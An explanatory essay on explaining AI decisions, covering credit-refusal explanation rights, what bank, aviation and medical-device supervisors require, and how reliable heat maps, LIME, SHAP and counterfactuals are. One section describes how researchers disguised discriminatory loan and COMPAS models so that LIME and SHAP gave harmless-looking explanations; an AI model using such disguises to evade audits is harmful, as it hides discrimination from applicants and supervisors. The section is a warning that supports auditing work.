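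In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, confirmed that this duty also covers complex algorithms and called for specific and accurate explanations (CFPB, 2022). A law firm warned at the time, in a note on JD Supra, that a lender could not avoid the duty by buying its model from another company.

In a second circular (2023), the CFPB said that a lender using AI may not tick a reason from the checklists on the agency's sample forms if that reason does not accurately describe why it refused the applicant. For example, if the lender's network refused a woman because of her missed payments, the lender could not tick "insufficient income" just because it was the closest reason listed.

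The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, which still listed them in June 2026. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew that day. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that it will not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

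The withdrawal did not change the law that the circulars interpreted, so lenders must still give specific reasons. Borrowers can still make the same arguments in court, and NCLC (2025), a guide for consumer lawyers, explains how to use the withdrawn documents there. But a borrower who receives an inaccurate reason can no longer expect the federal agency to apply its 2022 and 2023 interpretations on her behalf.

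An American borrower should receive reasons with the refusal or soon after it, while a European usually has to ask for an explanation. The American duty is narrower, though, because the lender has to say why it refused her but does not have to explain how its model works, tell her what change would have led to approval, or have a person reconsider the case. If the model is a deep network, the reasons would have to come from a post-hoc explanation, which may not be faithful to the model.

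### Do these rights produce useful explanations?

Research offers little help to a lender that wants to obey the European rules using a method that lawyers and engineers both accept, according to a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber. As SmarterArticles reports it, the review found that most academic work meant to connect law with explanation methods fails to do so. Fresz and colleagues accept that the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling created a real right, but criticise the research that should help companies to honour it.

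*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) examines the law on data protection, product safety and liability, and the duties of people who manage affairs for others, such as company directors. It finds that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, and that existing methods do not fully provide them. A method might therefore suit a court deciding who should pay for an accident but not a borrower who wants to contest a refused loan.

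*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) translates the AI Act's duties into properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and records whether each is mandatory, desirable or unspecified. It then ranks explanation methods by how well they match. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) presented explanations from current methods to a panel of legal scholars, and found the explanations hard to understand, lacking in information and poorly suited to helping people use their rights. The scholars still disagreed about the methods' prospects, and some were optimistic.

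Górski makes a more basic objection. He calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", meaning that a company can comply with transparency rules on paper without helping anyone. A bank might tell an applicant that income has 50% of the weight in its model, when her credit history decided her case. Even with the source code and every weight, she would not know what to do next. He adds that people expect a judge to give reasons that the facts and the law support, not to describe the firing of her neurons. He wants the same from lenders. They could keep the model's inner workings hidden, but they should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal.

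Part of this criticism concerns a practice the Court of Justice has already rejected. Under paragraph 59 of its judgment, a lender that sends an applicant only a formula breaches the GDPR. The more difficult criticism is that a deep network has no reasons of the kind the law requires. *An uninterpretable right* argues that legal explanations assume intelligible causes and a justification for the outcome, which most modern machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide. On this view, explanation rights give people misleading reassurance.

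An explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be true, which is the best reply to the claim that every technical explanation is a fiction. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a driver who says that the engine died because she forgot to press the clutch pedal. She leaves out the engine's physics and chemistry but still explains what happened. The lender's statement about £4,000 less debt can be true in the same way, and it gives the applicant something to act on. But the statement does not show that the lender was right to count the applicant's debts so heavily, which is where Górski's demand for a justification is strongest.

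Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* argues that opaque AI can plausibly supply the justifications the law wants if they are judged much as a Turing test would judge them, by whether they could pass for a person's. People also invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. But such a test would protect applicants poorly. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was easy to follow and might have passed, even though it seems to have described a calculation that the phone company never used.

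Górski's proposal carries a similar risk, because a lender could write a persuasive justification unrelated to why its network refused the applicant. His comparison with judges suggests a safeguard. A judge's stated reasons are supposed to support the ruling regardless of what led her to it, and Justice Bradley required the same of judges who see a COMPAS score. A loan officer could meet that standard if he would refuse the applicant on the facts in her file alone. If he would have approved the loan, the network's 11% estimate is the real reason for the refusal, and the lender owes her an explanation of it.

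## What must banks, aircraft makers and device makers show their supervisors?

The refused applicant needs an explanation of one estimate, the 11% that led to her refusal. A bank supervisor cares more about the thousands of estimates the same network makes, because a lender that keeps underestimating defaults could fail. Aviation and medical regulators also have to judge a whole system, often before anyone depends on it. They employ specialists who can read test results and technical documents, so they can use evidence that the applicant couldn't interpret.

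A firm might therefore satisfy its supervisor by showing that a system works, without showing how it works. *Explainable AI* (2026) calls this "trust by performance" and argues that firms should also supply explanations, because performance tests don't make clear where or why a system will fail. Supervisors differ in how firmly they insist on such explanations.

### American banks

For 15 years, the main American guidance on banks' models was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, staff who used a model were supposed to be able to question its assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

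SR 26-2 keeps "effective challenge", which means that objective experts criticise a model and get it changed if necessary. The critics need enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to make someone act. If the invented lender were a large American bank, the engineer who ran the search could not be the model's only critic.

The critics start with conceptual soundness, which covers the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and development tests. With a points score, they can check each item against what economists know about borrowing, such as whether a missed payment five years ago should count as much as one last month. The lender's network has no such items to check. The regulators accept that evaluating a model's theory does not suit every model, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more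 practical for some.

To benchmark the network, a critic could build a points score from the same past loans and test both models on later ones. If the two models predicted defaults equally well, the lender would have little reason to use the network. If the network did better, the critic could examine the applicants on whom they disagreed. But if all the loans came from boom years, both models could make the same mistake, and the comparison would not reveal it.

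Outcomes analysis, another part of validation, compares predictions with what happened. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 loans, each with an estimated 5% chance of default. It should expect about 50 defaults, and if borrowers default independently, the number will usually fall between 36 and 64. Eighty defaults would mean something is wrong. The lender could not tell from the count alone whether the network had learned a bad pattern or a recession had hit all its borrowers at once, and those problems need different remedies.

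SR 26-2 also covers models a bank buys. The vendor may withhold the code and data, but the bank should still understand the model's design and check its results.

The guidance does not bind banks. The regulators state that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. A supervisor who thinks the lender tested its network badly would therefore have to argue that the bank is unsafe, which is harder than pointing to a missing document.

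The regulators also left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers the lender's network because the network only estimates a probability. It would not cover a chatbot that summarised applicants' files for loan officers, even if the chatbot influenced more decisions, so the bank would have to choose its own controls for it.

### Canada and the case for a trade

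Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, has moved towards firmer expectations. In September 2025 it published the final Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline applies to federally regulated institutions, including banks and insurers, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found an explicit expectation in the 2023 draft that validators make sure the people concerned can understand a model. Most of the national guidelines they reviewed do not mention explainability but imply it by requiring banks to document a model's logic and have independent staff judge its soundness.

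Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors, argue that banks would struggle to meet such rules with deep networks. Nobody can conclusively attribute a network's output to particular combinations of inputs, so a bank cannot fully document its logic. If the model updates itself as new data arrive, it is unclear which updates count as changes the bank must review. A vendor may refuse to tell an independent validator how its product works. In a 2024 British survey, half the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

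The usual practice of matching scrutiny to risk makes compliance harder still, because complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings more intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that, under these rules, explanation matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

Supervisors could respond by banning such models from important decisions. The United Arab Emirates comes close, since its central bank does not consider a bought-in model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a general ban would cost banks and their customers the benefits of better predictions. They would first make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one, by comparing the two under a variety of conditions. A supervisor could then let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the standard for explanation, provided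 that it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" and the bank adds safeguards:

- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model's outputs stay consistent as conditions vary
- continuous monitoring, tighter control of data and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- a plan for withdrawing the model quickly if it proves faulty.

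Supervisors are more cautious about models that help set a bank's regulatory capital, the cushion it must hold against losses. A bank profits from a model that underestimates its risks, because it can then hold less capital. Supervisors might allow complex models only for certain kinds of lending, or set a stricter limit on how far such a model can reduce the capital requirement.

The first step in this proposal may do more good than the rest, because a bank that has to compare a complex model with a simpler one may find that it needs no exemption. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a Canadian report which argues that complex models are not always more accurate, and Caruana's readable pneumonia model did about as well as the opaque ones.

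The safeguards are weaker. A network that wrongly counts a harmless fact against applicants can do so consistently and still pass a stability test. A circuit breaker helps only if someone has chosen the right trigger. The lender could set one to stop its network if approvals fell by half in a week, but it would miss a slow rise in unfair refusals.

Requiring explanations could rule out some accurate models. International rules on capital models require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Dutch supervisors have noted that AI can produce counterintuitive results that turn out to be better estimates. An odd result, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, is a good reason to investigate a model but may not be a reason to reject it.

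### Aircraft

Aviation regulators have traditionally approved software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. If a requirement calls for a warning below 500 feet, an inspector can find the lines that produce the warning, and every other line must also serve some requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this method does not work for machine learning. No requirement specifies the weights of a trained network, so an inspector cannot trace requirements to them.

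A network with fixed weights can return the same output every time it receives the same input, so the paper is not quite right to attribute part of the problem to non-determinism. Even then, an inspector could not tell which requirement a given weight serves, or predict from the requirements what the network will do with an image it was not trained on.

In a March 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out "learning assurance" as a replacement for inspecting code. It means checking the data, the training process and the network's performance on new cases. EASA also calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, and defines it by what different people need to know and when.

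| Who needs an explanation | What it should help them do |
|---|---|
| Developers | Relate inputs to outputs, find the model's limits, and detect errors and bias |
| Certifiers | Approve and oversee the system, using similarly detailed information |
| Pilots and air traffic controllers | Anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has done |
| Maintenance staff and accident investigators | Work out what the system did and why |

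One of the paper's test cases is a system that finds the runway in camera images and guides the aircraft towards it. The manufacturer must choose and document methods of explaining the network to developers and certifiers. Some methods explain the network itself, for example by finding the images that a part of it responds to most strongly. Others explain a single output, for example by mapping the pixels that affected it. EASA gives these as examples because research has not settled which methods work best.

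EASA proposes judging explanations for crews by whether they are understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. Timeliness matters because a pilot on final approach has no time to study a map of pixels. EASA does not expect every explanation to increase trust, since a good one may warn the crew that the system has malfunctioned. Manufacturers are already designing systems that explain their output to crews. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes a decision aid from the company Kairós that compares options, points out uncertainty and is meant to make its reasoning traceable, while the pilot decides.

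Several of EASA's explainability objectives concern whether an output is reliable, not how the system reached it. The system must indicate its confidence in an output. It must also monitor whether its inputs fall within the conditions for which the manufacturer guarantees its performance, whether its outputs stay within set bounds, and whether its confidence remains high enough. If fog hides the runway, the system can warn the pilot that its guidance is unreliable without explaining how the network processes fog. The separate input check is useful because a network can report high confidence in a wrong output when the input is unfamiliar.

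The manufacturer must also provide a way to record enough data to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. After an accident, investigators should be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify any point where communication between the crew and the system failed. For airborne systems, EASA anticipates a memory unit that survives a crash.

EASA accepts that manufacturers may not always be able to open the "black box", and treats what remains unknown as a risk to reduce by other means, such as keeping networks out of the most safety-critical components. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will not at first accept networks trained on labelled examples in grades A or B. Networks trained on unlabelled data are limited to grades D and E.

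Failures that could destroy a large aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Performance tests can therefore help justify using a neural network in a less critical role, but no manufacturer could run enough of them to replace all other evidence in the most critical roles.

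### From concept paper to aviation rules

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA has begun turning its approach into rules. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a set of proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents the proposal as a framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. The consultation closed on 10 March 2026. In September Ryan reported that the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

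In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function can be and bans safety-related systems from learning while in service. A manufacturer can still retrain a network, but only offline, and must introduce the new version through a documented change. Companies must also monitor performance and keep traceable records. The ban on learning in service helps anyone who has to explain a system, because the network an investigator examines after an accident will be the one that was flying.

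The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale that black boxes are unsuitable on aircraft and in air traffic control if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, and that AI should meet the same standards as any other system. If "understand" means following the processing from input to output, this position would exclude the runway network, which EASA might approve for a limited role.

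EASA is extending its guidance to systems with more authority. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August, which covers systems that operate while the human supervisor is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). There may be nobody in the cockpit to read an explanation, so such systems would have to rely more on automatic monitoring and on records for engineers and investigators.

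In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking whether test evidence covers abnormal and rare conditions, whether the human's role is realistic, and how the operator will notice if the data change. It also suggests that an aviation company may not need to have an AI tool formally qualified if someone fully and independently checks its output. If staff rely on the output without that check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

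### Medical devices

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 similarly excludes software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device, and so from FDA review, if it meets four conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images, so radiology networks remain under supervision however well their makers explain them.

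The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. To enable independent review, a maker should describe in plain language what the software is for, what information it uses, how its method works, what data the developers relied on and how well the software performed in tests. The FDA doubts that clinicians can review a recommendation properly in an emergency, when they have little time.

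A description of the method may not be enough to judge a particular recommendation. Suppose software advises against a drug because the patient's kidneys are weak and cites the relevant clinical guideline. A doctor can check the blood test and the guideline. If a deep network gives the same advice and its maker states only that it learned from 200,000 patient records, the doctor cannot check why the advice applies to this patient.

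The 2026 revision made the exemption easier to obtain. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a clinician one specific recommendation instead of several options was generally considered a device. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The clinician must still be able to review the basis for the recommendation, which matters more when the software offers no alternative to compare.

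The maker of software that remains a device must show that it is safe and effective, but not that anyone can follow how the software reaches its outputs. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommended telling users that a device contains AI and describing its inputs, outputs, development data, performance and known limitations. A hospital could learn from this information that the maker had tested a network on few children, but not why the network marked a particular shadow on a scan.

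### What can take the place of an explanation?

| Supervisor | Recent direction | What it can accept when nobody can fully explain the model |
|---|---|---|
| American bank regulators | Looser | Comparison with other models, checks against outcomes, monitoring |
| Canada's OSFI | Tighter from May 2027 | Depends on how it applies the new guideline |
| EASA | First AI-specific rules on the way | Tests, limits on use, confidence warnings, recordings |
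| FDA | Looser for advice that clinicians can review | Evidence of safety and effectiveness |

EASA's direction is the hardest to classify because its proposal would add duties for manufacturers but also give them a way to get approval for networks that the older method of tracing code could not handle.

Performance evidence is most convincing when a supervisor can check the right answer. Engineers know where the runway was in each test image, and doctors can often confirm a suspected tumour with a biopsy. The lender has no such way to check whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a network could pass every outcome test in SR 26-2 while turning away thousands who would have. These mistaken refusals mostly harm the applicants, while the supervisor's main concern is the bank's safety, which losses on bad loans threaten.

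## Do the common methods for explaining a deep network describe it correctly?

A lender that has to explain a deep network's estimate needs a post-hoc explanation, and some supervisors are willing to rely on one. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors under which insurers might have to pair a complex model with an explanation tool such as LIME or Shapley values. Those two methods are among the most common, along with gradient heat maps and counterfactual search. Except for some heat maps, these methods compute something at least approximately true about the network, but people often misinterpret the result.

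### Gradient heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. To make one for a chest scan, a program runs the scan through the network and records the score for, say, "tumour". It then works backwards through the layers to find how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the program colours each pixel accordingly:

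heat of pixel i = ∂(score) / ∂(pixel i)

The same calculation on the lender's network gives the effect of one more pound of debt on the applicant's estimated risk. It is exact for tiny changes but can be badly wrong for larger ones. If the estimate barely moves until her debts fall by nearly £4,000, the gradient for debt will be close to zero.

Some variants try to address this problem, and others produce cleaner pictures. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline such as a black image, gradually changes it into the real image, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the total change in that pixel. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works back through the network. GradCAM measures the effect of the patterns that the network's last image-processing layer finds, rather than of single pixels, and Guided GradCAM combines it with Guided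 Backpropagation.

A heat map that looks cleaner can be a worse explanation of a network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Plain gradients and GradCAM gave different maps, as they should. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave the same maps no matter how many layers had random weights, on every network and dataset in the study.

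Integrated Gradients did better in numerical comparison than in visual inspection. On a photograph of a junco, a small bird, its map still showed the bird after the weights in several groups of layers were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer correlated with the original. The bird's outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the photograph's pixel values.

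In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation's maps still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. A radiologist who saw such a map on a scan might believe that the network had used the right area, even though a network that had learned nothing useful would have produced much the same map.

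A method that passes these tests can still mislead, since they show only that its maps depend on the weights in some way.

### LIME

LIME fits a simple formula to a network's behaviour around a single case. For the refused applicant, it would work like this:

1. Make many copies of her file with random changes to the 200 facts.
2. Run every copy through the network and record the estimated risk.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like her real file.
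4. Find the weighted sum of a few facts that best matches the network on those copies.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the last two steps as one problem, which is to choose the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the network, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes formulas that use many facts. If the chosen formula adds 0.6 percentage points of risk for each £1,000 of debt, LIME's explanation of debt's effect is 0.6.

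*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a paper on how explanations can hide discrimination, points out that a weighted sum can describe the boundary between approval and refusal well only where that boundary is roughly straight. If it curves sharply near the applicant, the result will depend on how close to the applicant a copy has to be to count.

Researchers usually can't check LIME's explanations of a deep network, because nobody knows the correct ones. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) instead tests LIME on a readable model of heart disease risk, whose most important inputs are known exactly. About four of the ten inputs that LIME ranked highest did not belong in the top ten. LIME put roughly 81% of pairs of inputs in the right order, and taking more samples did not help. SHAP, the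 usual software for Shapley values, got about 86% of pairs right with 25 samples and over 93% with 500. These figures are for importance across the whole model, so they do not show how often LIME is wrong about an individual person's case.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among players according to what each adds. SHAP treats the facts about an applicant as the players. It starts with a baseline, such as a typical value for each fact, then swaps in the applicant's own values one at a time and records how the model's output changes. Since the effect of a fact can depend on which others have already been swapped in, SHAP averages the changes over every possible order.

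Suppose the lender's network used only income and debt, and returned a credit score where higher is better. Typical values for both give 600. The applicant's income with typical debt gives 640, her debt with typical income gives 570, and her income and debt together give 590.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 640 − 600 = +40 | 590 − 640 = −50 |
| Debt first | 590 − 570 = +20 | 570 − 600 = −30 |
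| Average | +30 | −40 |

Income receives +30 and debt −40. The two shares add up to −10, which is exactly the difference between her score and the baseline. For any number of facts n, the share of fact j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of the other facts. The term v(S) is the average output when the facts in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before j, which is ½ for each row of the table. With 200 facts there are about 10⁶⁰ groups, so the software usually has to estimate the shares from a sample.

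The shares also depend on the baseline. Suppose the lender compares the woman with applicants it approved, whose typical values give 680. Her income with their debt gives 650, her debt with their income gives 610, and her own file still gives 590. Income now receives −25, the average of −30 and −20, while debt receives −65, the average of −70 and −60. Her income now counts against her instead of in her favour, although neither she nor the network has changed. Both results are correct, because she earns more than a typical applicant but less than a typical approved one. An American lender that has to state its reasons for refusal could therefore include her income or leave it out, depending on a choice of baseline that she may never hear about.

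Correlated facts cause another problem. When SHAP mixes one person's values with another's, it can create people who could not exist, such as someone with no credit cards and three missed card payments. The network was not trained on such people, but its outputs for them still affect the shares. *Fairness of Explanations* adds that SHAP can spread the credit for a protected characteristic, such as sex, over other facts correlated with it, which makes discrimination harder to see.

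Scoring groups of inputs instead of single inputs is a partial remedy. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when inputs are correlated, scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions, but scores for groups can succeed. For example, the lender might report one share for all the facts about debt instead of dividing it among thirty separate facts.

### Does a positive share mean that more is better?

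An applicant cannot tell from an income contribution of +30 whether earning more would raise her score, though she will probably conclude that it would. Suppose a network uses only income and scores her at 630, against an average of 600 across the baseline. The contributions must add up to the 30-point difference, and income is the only input, so it receives +30 whether the network's score is rising or falling at her level of income.

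Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For any share and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a moderately flexible network that has both. Someone who sees only the share therefore has no guarantee of beating a random guess about whether increasing that input would help, or whether it matters at all. The theorem covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and any other method that meets two conditions. Its shares must add up to the difference from the baseline, and when a model simply adds up separate effects, it must score each input by its own effect.

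The theorem concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on real networks. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, took 20 test cases for each, and varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at identifying inputs that made little difference. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, the kind the lender has. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

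This kind of mistake can affect medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain rules for excluding patients had no effect on the trial's result. But a value near zero can also mean that a rule helps in some combinations and harms in others.

### Counterfactual search

Instead of dividing credit, a counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell popularised the method in 2017 with the GDPR in mind, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) describes it as now the standard way to help people understand decisions about them. It treats the explanation as an optimisation problem:

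minimise ‖v‖ such that decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x)

The applicant's file is x, and v is a list of changes to it. A program tries changes until the network approves her, then looks for smaller changes that still get her approved.

Someone has to decide what "smaller" means. If the lender treats owing £4,000 less as a smaller change than going two more years without a missed payment, it will tell her about the debt. With a different scale, it might tell her about the missed payments instead. The program also needs to exclude impossible advice, such as becoming younger.

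The lender can check its claim about £4,000 exactly, so the claim is more dependable than a LIME coefficient or a Shapley share. It is also close to what the Court of Justice thought might satisfy the GDPR. But the claim covers only one altered version of her file. If the network is irregular, paying off £5,000 might not be enough even though £4,000 would have been. By the time she has saved the money, other details in her file will have changed too.

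She would learn more if £4,000 were the smallest change that works, because she would then know that nothing smaller helps. Practical search programs rarely guarantee this. They use approximate methods to find a fairly close file that the network approves, and a closer one may exist.

### How much can one explanation reveal?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025; latest version November 2026) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that these problems have a common cause. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other cases that the model's output alone left possible. If there is no limit on how abruptly a model's behaviour can change, then gradients, Shapley values and ordinary counterfactuals rule out nothing, because the model could match the explanation at one point and do anything elsewhere. Collecting any finite number of these explanations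 does not help.

The same methods become informative when people know that the model is simple enough. Gradients are informative if the model's slopes are limited and change gradually. Günther and colleagues show that Shapley values are informative for decision trees of limited depth. A counterfactual is informative for any of the models they consider if it is guaranteed to be the closest one.

Their definition is strict, because an explanation counts as uninformative even if it makes some behaviour very unlikely, as long as it doesn't rule that behaviour out. They leave such weaker evidence to future research. The result matters less to the lender's engineers, who can run the network on other cases, than to the applicant, who has only the letter. Günther and colleagues suggest adding facts about how stable the model is. For example, the lender could test every reduction in debt from £4,000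 to £10,000, in steps of £100, and tell the applicant if all of them would have led to approval.

### When methods disagree

In research first released in 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found that different methods often give different explanations of the same output. Some of this disagreement is error, but some arises because the methods measure different things. Suppose income above £40,000 has no further effect on the output of the lender's network, and an applicant earns £45,000. Her gradient for income is zero, because another pound makes no difference. Her Shapley share for income may still be large if the typical applicant earns £25,000.

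*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on artificial data and two public datasets, one of them about credit, and found that none was consistently best. It warns against choosing a method by reputation and recommends that AutoML tools show users which method they use and how faithful it was in tests. That would help the lender's engineers, but they still wouldn't know which question the applicant wants answered.

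The lender might also choose whichever explanation suits it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that most people who request explanations have interests opposed to those of the company providing them, which gives the company a motive to manipulate the explanations. It can do this without falsifying anything, for example by switching to a more convenient baseline.

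### Models built to deceive

A dishonest company could go further and build a model to fool the explanation software. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this as a warning by disguising models that based their decisions on a single protected characteristic, so that LIME and SHAP would give harmless-looking explanations.

One test used records of 1,000 German loan applicants and a model that judged them by gender alone. After the model was disguised, LIME ranked a harmless feature, loan payments as a share of income, first for 91% of test applicants, and SHAP no longer ranked gender first for 85% of them. In another test, a disguised model judged criminal defendants from the COMPAS data by race alone. LIME ranked a meaningless, made-up feature first for every test defendant, and SHAP failed to rank race first for 84% of them.

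The disguised models that fooled LIME made exactly the same decisions as the originals on the test data, but those that fooled SHAP matched the originals on only 80% of the loan applicants and 91% of the defendants.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this deception. *Fairness of Explanations* is more pessimistic about post-hoc methods in general and recommends that auditors inspect a model's weights or that companies use readable models. But comparing the approval rates of men and women would have exposed the German model without inspecting its weights or using a readable model.

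### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even a faithful explanation may not help someone prove that she was wrongly refused. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examined counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for a short rule that nearly always leads to the same decision in similar cases. It did not test SHAP.

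One of their examples uses the same German loan data. A large decision tree rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help, and LIME confirmed that the tree favoured larger loans in this range. The applicant therefore appears to have an excellent case for challenging the refusal.

But the explanation does not show which of the two decisions is wrong. Suppose a lender wants to approve people who have at least a 50% chance of repaying. Its model refuses someone whose true chance is 20% but would approve a nearly identical person whose chance is 25%. The refusal is correct, and the mistake would be to approve the second person. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that when a counterfactual or an anchor conflicts with common sense, this shows only that the model gets some similar case wrong. When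 a LIME explanation conflicts with common sense, this shows only that the model's estimate for some similar case is inaccurate, which may not affect any decision.

They recommend giving applicants other evidence. An applicant could see her data and try corrections in the model, which would show whether a wrongly recorded debt had caused the refusal. She could also submit facts that the model did not use.

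Their third proposal is to tell her whether equally good models disagree about her. Suppose the lender trained its network 100 times from different random starting weights, all the versions were about equally accurate, and 30 would have approved her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a version picked at random would have at least a roughly 30% chance of deciding her case wrongly. This figure is not the chance that her refusal was wrong, since the 30 approvals may be the mistakes. The disagreement would still give her a good argument for having a person review her file, because the outcome depended partly on luck.

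### What the methods are good for

These methods are most useful for debugging, where a misleading explanation only wastes an engineer's time. Suppose a heat map suggests that a network is diagnosing disease from a hospital's watermark on its X-rays. The engineer can erase the watermark from a few hundred images and run them again. If the scores change, the network was using the watermark, even if the map is unreliable in other cases. If the map shows nothing suspicious, she learns much less, because it may have missed a fault.

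Bilodeau and colleagues prove that plain gradients can always show whether a sufficiently small change in an input has a noticeable effect, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients may not. LIME is safer to use when the software reports how closely its simple formula matched the network on the altered copies, because a poor match is a reason to ignore the coefficients.

Shapley values give only each input's share of the gap between a person's score and a stated baseline. They are easiest to interpret for models that add up separate curves, one for each input, like the simplest of Caruana's pneumonia models. In these models, an input's share is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height. But a doctor who has such a model can read the curves directly, without Shapley values.

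Bilodeau and colleagues found that running the model many times can work better than complicated attribution methods for finding out what would happen if some fact changed. The lender could try 20 values for each of the applicant's 200 facts, one fact at a time, in 4,000 runs. Testing every pair of facts this way would take nearly eight million runs, which is feasible for a small network. Testing every combination of values for one set of ten facts would take about ten trillion runs, so direct testing can answer specific questions about the network but can't describe all of it.

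## How much of a deep network's inner working can researchers read?

A lender can answer specific questions about its network by running it on chosen cases, without looking inside. Mechanistic interpretability research looks inside a network and tries to identify its computations. Researchers can now trace some of the steps a large language model takes to reach some of its answers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has used such methods to examine models before releasing them. But researchers still can't read most of what a large model computes, and they disagree about how much of it they need to read.

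### Why a unit rarely has one meaning

The obvious approach is to find out what makes each unit active, which worked fairly well on early image networks. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a unit that responded to cars and took its input partly from units that responded to wheels. Amodei adds that language models were much harder because, although a few of their units had a clear meaning, most responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

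Researchers attribute this to superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern across several units instead of having a unit to itself. Suppose a network has to keep track of three facts about an applicant using only two numbers:

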